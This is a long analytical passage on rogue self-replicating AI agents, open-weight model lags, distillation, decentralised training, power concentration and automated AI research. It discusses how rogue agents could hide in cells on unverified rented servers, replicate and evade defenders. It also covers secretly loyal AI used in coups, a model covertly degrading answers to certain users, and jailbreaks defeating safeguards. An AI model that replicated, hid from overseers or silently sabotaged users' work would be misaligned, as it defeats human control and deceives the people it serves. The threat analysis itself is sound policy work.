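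After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI invited a three-person team from METR to investigate. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the records because there were far too many to read by hand. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). This is one person's impression, but Cotra had seen the evidence, and her impression is hard to reconcile with the view that the danger is decades away.

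By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. This makes agents' failures in tests so far less reassuring.

### Little compute, many defenders

The claim that the harm would be limited is stronger than the claim that it is far off. Rogue agents, and small developers generally, would have only a tiny fraction of the frontier companies' compute, which limits how fast their systems could improve. The frontier companies would also keep producing stronger models, which defenders would use. To stay dangerous, a population of rogue agents would need to keep pace with the frontier while hiding from the police. Hiding would get harder as the population grew, because each additional rented server requires a payment that somebody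 could question.

One proponent of this view forecasts that rogue agents will never hold more than 1% of the compute used to run AI models. That may well be right, but figures from Chan and colleagues imply that 1% of OpenAI's capacity alone would match the daily output of 200,000 researchers. Such a workforce would not overtake OpenAI, but it could still run an enormous amount of fraud.

Rogue agents could be hard to eliminate even if they held only a small share of computing power. Some companies rent out servers with eight H100s without checking customers' identities. Agents working in dozens of separate cells, each with its own accounts and suppliers, would be about as hard to root out as a criminal network. Several people who think rogue agents could never rival a frontier company still expect that shutting them all down would be very difficult.

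### What happened with earlier worms

Defenders have dealt with self-spreading software since November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the early internet. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, and the extra copies brought machines to a standstill. It reached roughly 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected. Within days, administrators had disconnected machines, analyzed the program and shared fixes.

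Later worms spread much faster. Slammer, in January 2003, doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first and reached about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, before anyone could react. Network operators then blocked the traffic it used. Because it was stored only in memory, owners could remove it by restarting and patching the machine.

The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows computers and checked for instructions at a new list of web addresses that it generated each day. Microsoft, researchers and the bodies that manage internet addresses worked out the lists in advance and took control of the addresses. In 2017 the researcher Marcus Hutchins largely halted the WannaCry worm, which had hit more than 200,000 computers, by registering a single web address that it checked before it ran.

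A replicating AI system would spread more slowly than the Slammer worm, which gives defenders more time. At one doubling every four days, each copy produces about 0.17 new copies a day (ln 2 ÷ 4), so the number of copies shrinks if defenders remove them within about 5.8 days on average (1 ÷ 0.17). The same calculation for Slammer gives 12 seconds. A cloud company that watches its servers could plausibly find an intruder within five days, but the owner of a hijacked television box might never look for one.

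Past worms give less reason for confidence in patches. Six months before Slammer appeared, Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it used, and it did the same two months before WannaCry, but many owners had not installed the fixes. Conficker lost contact with its makers but stayed on infected machines for years. Defenders beat these worms by finding something in them that stayed the same, such as a type of traffic or a web address. An agent that can rewrite its own tools might change whatever gave it away.

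Sceptics answer that an attacker's success depends on how well its target is defended. Once one frontier model has repeatedly attacked a system and another has fixed the flaws it found, a weaker model running on stolen hardware should be unable to break in. This is plausible for banks and cloud companies, but much less plausible for hospitals and small manufacturers that still run software from the early 2000s and whose staff rarely use even the free tools that would find their worst flaws. The answer also assumes that defenders can get the strongest models. If frontier companies withheld those models, by choice or by government order, while open-weight models kept improving, replicating systems would face weaker defences.

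## The case that spreading AI development is safer than concentrating it

Defenders can use the strongest models only if whoever controls them allows it, and some people think withholding those models is more dangerous than replication. They fear that only a few companies or states will automate AI research and that these few will become too powerful for anyone to check. They argue that if many people had comparable systems, no single actor could dominate, more people would find faults and build defences, and one organisation's mistakes would not affect everyone.

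Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group fast.ai, made this case in June 2026, in a thread reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Howard proposed that the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI research but let everyone else use it. He argued that this rule would "by definition" stop the frontier from advancing and would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Howard himself wants to open self-improvement to as many people as possible rather than slow it, and he offered the rule as a test of companies that call for a slowdown.

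### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Howard was responding to Anthropic, which had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but it has additional safeguards. One safeguard was hidden from users, though Anthropic disclosed it in the 319-page system card, the safety document published with the model.

According to the original passage, which Willison quoted, Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with frontier model development, such as building the systems that run large training jobs or designing AI chips, but Anthropic would secretly make the answers less useful. It could do this by altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or fine-tuning a small set of weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of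 organisations. Those organisations presumably included many of the people best placed to compete with Anthropic or check its work.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the limits to a worry about speeding up AI development as a whole, and especially about helping other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic said it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson also cited national security, saying that the limits protected an American and allied lead in chips and the software that runs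 on them. These reasons support different policies. If a company wanted only to slow AI development, it would restrict its own research too, which it would not do to stay ahead of competitors or foreign adversaries.

The protest began within hours and included people who usually side with Anthropic. Goldman (2026) collected the main complaints in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, wrote that concentrating these capabilities slows science and is bad for humanity overall.

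Anthropic apologised on June 10 and made the limits visible. Its apps began sending flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifying the user. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 received a refusal with a reason, unless they had arranged for another model to take over. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced the company's explanation of why it had first hidden the limits. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, and that it could target a hidden one more narrowly and launch sooner with few false alarms.

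In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the secrecy a serious mistake but considered it legitimate for Anthropic to stop others from using its models to develop frontier systems. The reversal dealt only with the secrecy, so Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while its competitors got a weaker one. The difference is considerable on coding tests. Fable 5 solved 80% of the realistic programming problems in SWE-bench Pro, and Opus 4.8 solved about 69%. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, Fable 5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8.

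### Would Howard's rule hold the frontier still?

The frontier could still advance under Howard's rule, because the frontier is the best model that anyone has. If a rival used the leader's model to build a better one, that model would become the frontier and the rival would become the leader. The old leader could also keep working with human researchers and its previous model. This would have been a tolerable handicap in June 2026. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its research staff, and it had not seen AI double its pace of progress for any sustained period.

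Suppose the top model lets a company work at 1.5 times the ordinary pace and the next-best model at 1.2 times. Howard's rule would slow the leader from 1.5 to 1.2, so the frontier would move a fifth more slowly. A rival three months behind, working at 1.5, would gain 0.3 months of progress each month and catch up in ten months. After that, the rule would hardly slow anyone, because the leader would lose access only to its own newest model, and the runner-up's model would be almost as good.

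The rule also has a loophole, because it applies to the company with the top-ranked model, but companies use their best systems internally before anyone outside can rank them. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes a related rule without this loophole, under which a company that deploys a model for its own staff must also offer it to researchers at other AI companies. Unlike Howard's version, it lets the leading company keep using the model.

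According to the essay, the slowdown would come from incentives. If Anthropic built an excellent coding model, Google DeepMind could use it straight away and spend its own money on something Anthropic lacked, such as better scientific data. Each company would then have less reason to pay for the next advance in automated research. But the essay acknowledges that its rule would probably speed up AI progress at first by helping lagging companies compete again. Companies also earn a lot from selling coding models, so they would keep building them. And a company might technically comply while charging rivals absurd prices or giving them a weakened version.

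Both rules would do more to prevent a runaway lead than to slow progress at the frontier. This is hardly a problem for Howard, who cares about the balance of power and opposes a slowdown. But people who fear careless developers have a serious objection, because his rule would give many more people access to the best research tool.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-enabled coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), explains why an imbalance of power matters. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them can refuse. The report describes three ways in which AI more capable than human experts could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access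 to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or developing weapons.

Automated development would also remove people from the companies that build AI. Dozens or hundreds of employees may now work on a major release, and any of them can object, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI systems did their jobs, an executive who wanted to make a model secretly loyal to himself or herself might not have to persuade anyone. The company could assign some of its AI systems to audit the others, but the same executive might control the auditors.

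A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that such a coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their systems and could not easily use other people to control them. If this is right, concentrating AI in a few hands does not protect against a takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that most advocates of concentration fear.

The remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose require several independent holders of frontier systems, not thousands. They want AI projects to share their best systems with multiple stakeholders and governments to buy critical AI from more than one provider. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, similarly want each branch of government to have AI systems that check those of other branches and of private companies. A court could run such checks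 without every small software firm having the same model. So the fear of coups is a strong reason to have more than one holder, but it does little to justify letting anyone build and release whatever they like.

### Could many AI powers stay in balance?

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren Millidge, 2026) compares a future in which one AI controls everything with one in which many AIs of roughly equal power coexist. People have to align a single AI correctly on the first attempt, whereas with many AIs they can learn from a failure and do better with the next system. Researchers in 2015, who had never seen anything like GPT-4, would almost certainly have failed to align it in one attempt, but a few years of trial and error with earlier models produced methods that work reasonably well.

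Millidge also expects weaker powers to combine against a leader, as players do in strategy games, though this may not work if the lead is too large. To pull away decisively, the leader must be able to double its capabilities much faster than its closest competitor can catch up. Millidge thinks this is unlikely while training a successor takes three to six months.

Whether several developers can together balance a leader depends on how fast AI improves. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. At that rate, a company three months ahead has software about 1.6 times as efficient as its rivals' (2^(3/4.5)), so two rivals that each have as much compute as the leader could together outweigh it. In their model of fully automated research, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or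 about 17 months, a three-month lead would make the leader's software about 14 times as efficient, and two such rivals would fall far short. A balance among many powers is therefore plausible if progress stays close to its present pace, but fragile in an intelligence explosion.

Millidge sees risks in the balanced world too. Competition might favour AIs that put all their effort into their own expansion over those that put some into helping people. He also notes that any defences strong enough to stop a misaligned AI from taking over would stop a well-aligned one from removing its misaligned competitors.

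### Many developers, few base models

Past releases give some support to the argument that more people would find more faults. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that after many releases, the public found problems that the companies' testers had missed. It adds that a sole developer would probably put less effort into testing than a community of developers and users, and would be an attractive target for thieves. The model behind the Hugging Face incident was internal, so outsiders could not test it beforehand.

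Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) make a related argument about discovery in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. Drawing on research into organisations and complex systems, they expect deep breakthroughs to come more from groups of AI agents that differ in how they think than from a single superintelligent agent.

But the number of developers is a poor measure of that kind of diversity, because many build on the same few base models. Suppose a hundred developers each use AI to look for a particular flaw, and each has an independent 5% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If they rely on only three base models, and developers using the same model all get the same result, the chance falls to 14% (1 − 0.95³). The real chance is somewhere in between, since developers fine-tune their models and ask different questions, but adding a fourth model would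 help much more than adding a thousand users of the same three.

Sharing base models also spreads their faults. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that making Fable 5 generally available created two new ways for a misaligned model to do harm, by undermining research at other large AI developers and decisions inside major governments. A secret loyalty in a popular open-weight model could spread even more widely, because it might survive fine-tuning and reach products whose makers had never heard of the people who planted it.

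When developers are independent, spreading development among them limits the damage from some errors. If one bank's fraud detector has a flaw, other banks' detectors can still work. But this benefit applies only to errors that stay where they happen. If an error produces something that spreads, each additional developer is another possible source.

### When defences are slower than attacks

Giving everyone the same AI helps defenders only if they can act on its advice quickly enough. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

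The Covid-19 pandemic shows how little time faster vaccine design can save. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within about two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only about two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after trials, and most people waited longer still for a dose.

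Current models speed up the design of defences. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5, six teams, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, spent 16 hours designing protection against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In a real outbreak, though, people would still have to produce the protection and get it to farms while the disease spread on its own from field to field.

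Chan and colleagues are more hopeful about software, where attacks and defences can both move at the speed of AI, although they note that organisations' procedures can slow defenders down. A replicating AI system would bring some of the virus's advantage into software, because it installs itself, whereas somebody has to get the fix onto each vulnerable machine. This is a small problem for a web browser that updates overnight, but a serious one for a television box whose manufacturer no longer issues updates.

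The order in which people get access therefore matters, as well as how many get it. Anthropic first offered Mythos models to selected partners who protect critical software, giving them time to find and fix flaws before the public release of Fable 5. This concentrated access temporarily to benefit defenders. Howard's rule would give defenders no such head start, since everyone except the leader would get the best model at once.

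### Wide access with limits on replication

Most arguments for distributing AI require only that many people can use it, not that anyone's AI can replicate. A hospital checking its software for flaws and a university testing a company's safety claims both need a capable model, but neither needs copies that keep running after someone closes the account. Evans and colleagues imagine agents splitting into copies to work on a hard problem, but even these groups dissolve once they have solved the problem.

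People who fear that a government or company might cut off everyone else's access to AI have a reason to want copies of a model that nobody can take back. Downloading the weights to their own machines would give them this protection without the model having to spread by itself, and they could still turn those machines off.

Replication also undermines one of Millidge's comparisons. He argues that if attackers have no great advantage, a mostly aligned population of AIs could keep a few rogue ones in check, much as societies do with criminals. But a rogue AI system, unlike a criminal, could copy itself. If it doubled every four days, there would be about a thousand copies after forty days. A society can tolerate a much smaller proportion of misaligned systems if they can multiply.

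A limit on replication alone would still permit authorised copying, but would bar agents from setting up copies on machines their operators do not control. A filter like the one on Fable 5 would probably enforce it badly, because engineers routinely install models on second servers, and an escaping agent's request may look the same. Anyone with a model's weights could also remove the restriction.

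Restricting what an agent can reach is more promising. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* recommends the principle of least authority, under which each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. An agent that improves customs software, for example, needs test data and a fixed amount of compute, but not a payment account or permission to rent machines. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some automated research systems to run in isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection, partly to stop weights from leaving. That could work for frontier developers, whom regulators can identify. A small developer who gives an agent more access to save time would be much harder to catch, unless the companies that rent out computers also checked.

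Limiting replication would do nothing to prevent coups or to stop a company from keeping its best model for its own research. To address these dangers too, the limit could be combined with a duty for companies to share access to their models, since outside researchers can use a model on its owner's servers without receiving its weights. Governments would have to write the rules carefully. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism for slowing AI research could let a government hold back every company except one it favours.

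## How capable models reach many developers

Most developers begin by paying for access to a model that stays on its owner's servers. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown advertised access for $20 a month, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. OpenAI can end a subscriber's access at any time, but the subscriber keeps what the model has already produced, such as working code or a dataset.

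### Open weights and distillation

Anyone who downloads open weights keeps them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the company that released them also can no longer monitor for misuse, ban users or repair safeguards. Developers without suitable hardware can pay a hosting company to run the weights, and if that company stops offering the model, another can run the same weights.

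A company that restricts its own model can delay the spread of an ability but not stop it. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 software flaws. About five months after that access began, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

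The supply of new open-weight models is easier to disrupt than the supply of existing ones, because only a handful of companies can afford to train them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Zhipu has postponed releases because American export rules have reduced its access to advanced chips. If such companies stopped publishing weights, thousands of developers would keep the models they had and fall further behind each month.

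Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many tasks, records the answers and fine-tunes its own model to reproduce them. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $25,000 at $25 per million tokens, a tiny sum compared with the cost of the research behind the original model. The developer then has its own weights and some of the stronger model's ability. The stronger model's supplier can close the accounts used to collect the answers, but it cannot control the new model.

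A company can prevent distillation by keeping a model internal, since distillation works only while the developer can query the stronger model. Companies can also make distillation harder by hiding the model's reasoning, because a student model learns more from worked steps than from final answers. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026 and that DeepSeek is struggling with the change, though several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation.

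The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of distilling Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak results on cyber tests give the accusation some support. Distillation could explain those results, since a distilled model learns best the topics covered by the questions put to the original model, but a company that trained its model less on hacking would get similar results.

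### Published methods, falling costs and theft

Papers and code spread the knowledge of how to build models, and nobody can withdraw them once other people have copies. Code can matter much more than the paper it accompanies. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) started from a training method developed by the Japanese company Sakana AI. Their first approximation of it had a prediction error of 3.24 on a small text dataset, against about 1.32 for ordinary training. They then inspected Sakana's public code and found several essential details they had left out. After they added those details, changed one setting and used a stronger network, the error fell to 1.36. A frontier developer that publishes general ideas but keeps its code private may therefore keep much of its lead.

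Falling costs let more people use models that have already spread. In AISI's tests, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. No supplier can withdraw a more efficient design, but the price of running it can rise again if chips are scarce. Demand for tokens already appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a group that measures trends in AI.

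A thief who takes weights from a company's servers avoids the lag and may get a model that the company has never released. If the thief posts the weights online, the owner is in the same position as a company that published them. Meta ended up in this position in 2023, when it gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. A government or criminal group that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret, so theft would probably add only one or two powerful holders unless the thief also leaked the weights.

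### How far behind the open models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch calculated the lag for each day from January 1 to May 28 by taking the highest-scoring open-weight model and counting back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better.

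Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous because a model that is probably still behind can pass. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher raises the average lag to six months. The gap in scores was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

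Epoch gives two reasons to think the true lag is longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. The leading companies also do not always release their best models.

Later estimates vary widely. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days older. No other open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

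The growth from 64 to 93 days shows why the lag at release understates the typical lag. Between releases, the open models' lag grows by one day each day. If a new open leader appeared every 60 days, always starting 64 days behind, the average lag would be 94 days (64 + 60/2).

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured longer lags than Epoch. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, while Epoch found a lag of four months for the period surrounding that test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the June model matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. For hacking alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October. Tom's Hardware reports that chip restrictions and defences against distillation could stretch the general lag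 to nine months. The measurements so far suggest a range of three to eight months, and much of the spread comes from which tests are used and how catching up is defined.

### What a four-month lag means for long tasks

Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, and the best open model is four months behind the best closed one. When the closed model can complete 40-hour tasks, the open model can complete 20-hour tasks. More generally, if the lag is L months and the doubling time is D months, the open model's task length is 2^(−L/D) times the closed model's.

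| Lag | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 59% | 74% |
| 4 months | 40% | 50% | 67% |
| 8 months | 16% | 25% | 45% |

The same lag is a bigger disadvantage when progress is fast and when projects are long. For example, a closed model might finish half of its 40-hour tasks, and an open one half of its 20-hour tasks. If each model's risk of making a fatal mistake stays constant from hour to hour, the closed model would succeed on a 160-hour project about 6% of the time and the open one about 0.4%. A person could remove most of this difference by splitting the project into short pieces and checking each one, but the work would then be less automated.

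### Why the lag may differ for research

None of these indices measures the ability to run an AI research programme, and the lag varies a good deal between abilities. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks but nearly seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model must sustain a long attack. AISI could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it failed to stay on task over many steps. If the second explanation is right, the longer lag is the better guide to AI research, which also requires persistence. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

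CAISI's software tests give another reason for caution. On a public benchmark of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private benchmark, where models rewrite programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private result is probably more relevant, because research consists largely of problems nobody has put into a public benchmark.

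Small differences in lag can also hide a large difference in usefulness. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in 2026. Yet according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, also describes K3 as a true frontier model. The important date for automated research is when an open model first becomes good enough to do it, and that date is hard to estimate from an average lag across benchmarks.

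The lag in research ability could be shorter than the lag in general ability. A small developer can fine-tune an open model for research alone, even if this makes it worse at everything else, and can copy published methods instead of discovering its own.

### Training one model over the internet

Decentralised training could let many small developers build a model that no large company would give them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use the term only for runs in which a community supplies the machines and no central organisation coordinates them. They use "distributed training" for runs that one company spreads over several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

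In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process a different batch of data and then combine their results after every step, which may take only seconds. A model with 72 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 144 gigabytes. Sending that much over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 3.2 hours, so a home or office that had to do it after every step would spend nearly all its time waiting. Low-communication training avoids most of this traffic:

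1. Every participant downloads the same starting weights and takes a different share of the data.
2. Each one trains its own copy for many steps, perhaps 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each one works out how far its weights have moved and compresses the result, for example by sending only the largest changes and rounding them.
4. The network averages these changes and applies them to the shared weights, and everyone begins another round from there.

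With K participants, the update is θ ← θ + η · (1/K) Σ(θₖ − θ), where θ is the shared weights, θₖ is participant k's weights after its local steps, and η sets how far to move. Waiting 500 steps between exchanges cuts their number 500-fold, a reduction Kryś and colleagues describe as common. Compressing each exchange to a hundredth of its size would shorten it from 3.2 hours to about two minutes. But the copies drift apart while they train separately, so averaging them after too many local steps gives a worse model.

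INTELLECT-1, an early example with 10 billion weights, used chips on different continents that synchronised once every 38 minutes. The largest prominent run so far is Covenant-72B, which Clark described in *ImportAI 449* in March 2026. About 20 participants, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with the hardware could join, so the organisers used software to score each participant's update and select which to include. The model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, scoring 67.1 against 65.7 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

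Covenant-72B was trained on about 160 chips, while frontier runs use tens to hundreds of thousands. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, which gives about 4.8 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B. Epoch's database lists 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek V4-Pro and, as a speculative estimate, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Covenant-72B therefore used about 1/20 as much computation as DeepSeek V4-Pro and about 1/140 as much as GPT-5.

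It also depended on participants with expensive equipment. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1.15 terabytes for this model, and each participant had to hold a full copy. A server with eight B200s has enough memory but costs several hundred thousand dollars.

Toth and Oprisa's BlockTrain aims to remove this requirement by splitting a model into blocks that learn separately, so each machine needs enough memory for only one block. Their tests used small models, and the best result came from a single chip. In simulations of an unreliable network, the model learned almost as well as usual when 86% of updates arrived in time, but its quality dropped sharply when fewer than about 60% did. A network of home computers that connect and disconnect could easily fall below that level.

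For now, a small developer has little reason to join a decentralised training run, since it can download a much better model for free. Decentralised training would matter more if companies stopped releasing weights. Kryś and colleagues also consider it well suited to the later stages of training, which need less communication, so a group could continue training the last good open-weight model. Every participant would have a copy of the result, and no supplier could withdraw it.

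### What each developer can afford to run

A model with 500 billion weights may fit on a hard drive, but running it takes about 500 gigabytes of fast memory, even when it is compressed to one byte per weight. That would fill sixteen high-end gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in this compressed form on rented data-centre chips. A hobbyist with one gaming card has to use a smaller model, though Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on one card match the frontier's performance within a year or less.

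Prices for hosted models give a rough idea of how many copies each developer could afford to run. In July 2026 AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. AISI had set that token limit for an agent attacking a simulated network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. If one copy completes one such run a day, these figures are also its daily cost.

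A thousand copies of GLM-5.2 would then cost $46,000 a day, or nearly $17 million a year. A well-funded start-up could afford thousands of copies of DeepSeek V4-Pro, but that model is weaker. In AISI's network tests, it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier.

A frontier developer such as OpenAI, which can generate 10 trillion tokens a day, could run at least 100,000 such copies. The number is probably far higher, because most of the tokens in a run are presumably text that the agent rereads, and reading takes much less computing power than writing. If only one token in a hundred is new, the same capacity would support ten million copies.

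Training is much further out of a small developer's reach. The estimates below use METR's 2024 figure of $2 per hour for an H100 chip and assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The estimate of the frontier developer's training time also assumes 100,000 of these chips.

| | Hobbyist | Start-up | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $100 a month | $100,000 a month | Billions of dollars a year |
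| Copies of GLM-5.2 kept busy | One, for two days a month | 72 | – |
| Copies of DeepSeek V4-Pro kept busy | 3 | 2,800 | – |
| Copies of its own models kept busy | – | – | 100,000 to 10 million |
| Chip-hours it could rent instead | 50 a month | 50,000 a month | – |
| Time to repeat GPT-5's training | 76,000 years | 76 years | 19 days |

If scarcity doubled the price of chips, the two smaller developers would need twice as long. In practice, both would download a finished model and use their chip-hours to change it, rather than try to repeat GPT-5's training. In PostTrainBench, a test that Clark describes, an agent has ten hours on one H100 to fine-tune a small model. The hobbyist's 50 chip-hours would be enough for five attempts, and the start-up's would be enough for 5,000.

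## Whether a small developer's AI can improve itself

Hobbyists have been able to run automated AI research at home since March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a free program called autoresearch. It has about 630 lines of code and needs one graphics card. An agent uses it to experiment all night on the training of a small language model. According to Garry's List, only three files matter: one stays fixed, the agent edits another, and a person writes the third. A run goes like this:

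1. The person writes a page of plain English telling the agent how to go about the research.
2. The agent makes a change to the code that trains the model. It might raise the learning rate, for example, which sets how far the weights move at each step.
3. The changed code trains a new model for exactly five minutes.
4. The program measures how well the new model predicts text that was not in its training data.
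5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous code.
6. The agent goes back to step 2.

Limiting each training run to five minutes allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. The limit makes the comparison fair whatever the agent changes. A larger model might learn more from each example, but it gets through fewer examples in the same time. The limit also makes the results depend on the hardware, because a change that helps on a fast card may do harm on a slow one.

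Karpathy left the agent running for about 48 hours, and it found roughly 20 changes that lowered the prediction error. VibeCodeHQ reports that the gains added up and that all of them carried over to a model with twice as many layers. Bansal (2026) reports in *Karpathy's Autoresearch* that agents in another run made 110 changes to the code in twelve hours and reduced the error without slowing training. The models are very small, though. Autoresearch is built on nanochat, which can train a model like OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 in about two hours on eight H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $32.

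Other people soon connected many of these agents. On the night of March 8, 35 agents ran 333 experiments without supervision on a peer-to-peer network run by the company Hyperspace, according to VentureBeat. A project called autoresearch@home gave agents a shared memory so that they could learn from one another's experiments and avoid repeating them, as Baggio explained at its launch in *Autoresearch@home*. Whenever one agent beats the best score, its version becomes the starting point for all the others. In total, the project's 81 agents ran 2,300 experiments and produced ten insights about pre-training, according to BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights*.

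If every experiment took the standard five minutes, one machine could have run Hyperspace's 333 experiments in only 28 hours and autoresearch@home's 2,300 in eight days.

### Better small models, the same researcher

Autoresearch does not create a self-improvement loop, because the model doing the research improves a different model. The researcher is usually a large commercial model such as Claude, while the model it improves is roughly the size of GPT-2 and could not edit training code. However good the small model becomes, the same large model runs the next night's experiments, with the easiest improvements already made.

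*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study systems that improve against a fixed outside test, usually with people checking the results. Very few systems approve and apply their own changes without human review, and even fewer also rewrite the test that defines "better". The survey covers only published work, so it would miss a frontier company's unpublished system that improves itself without human review.

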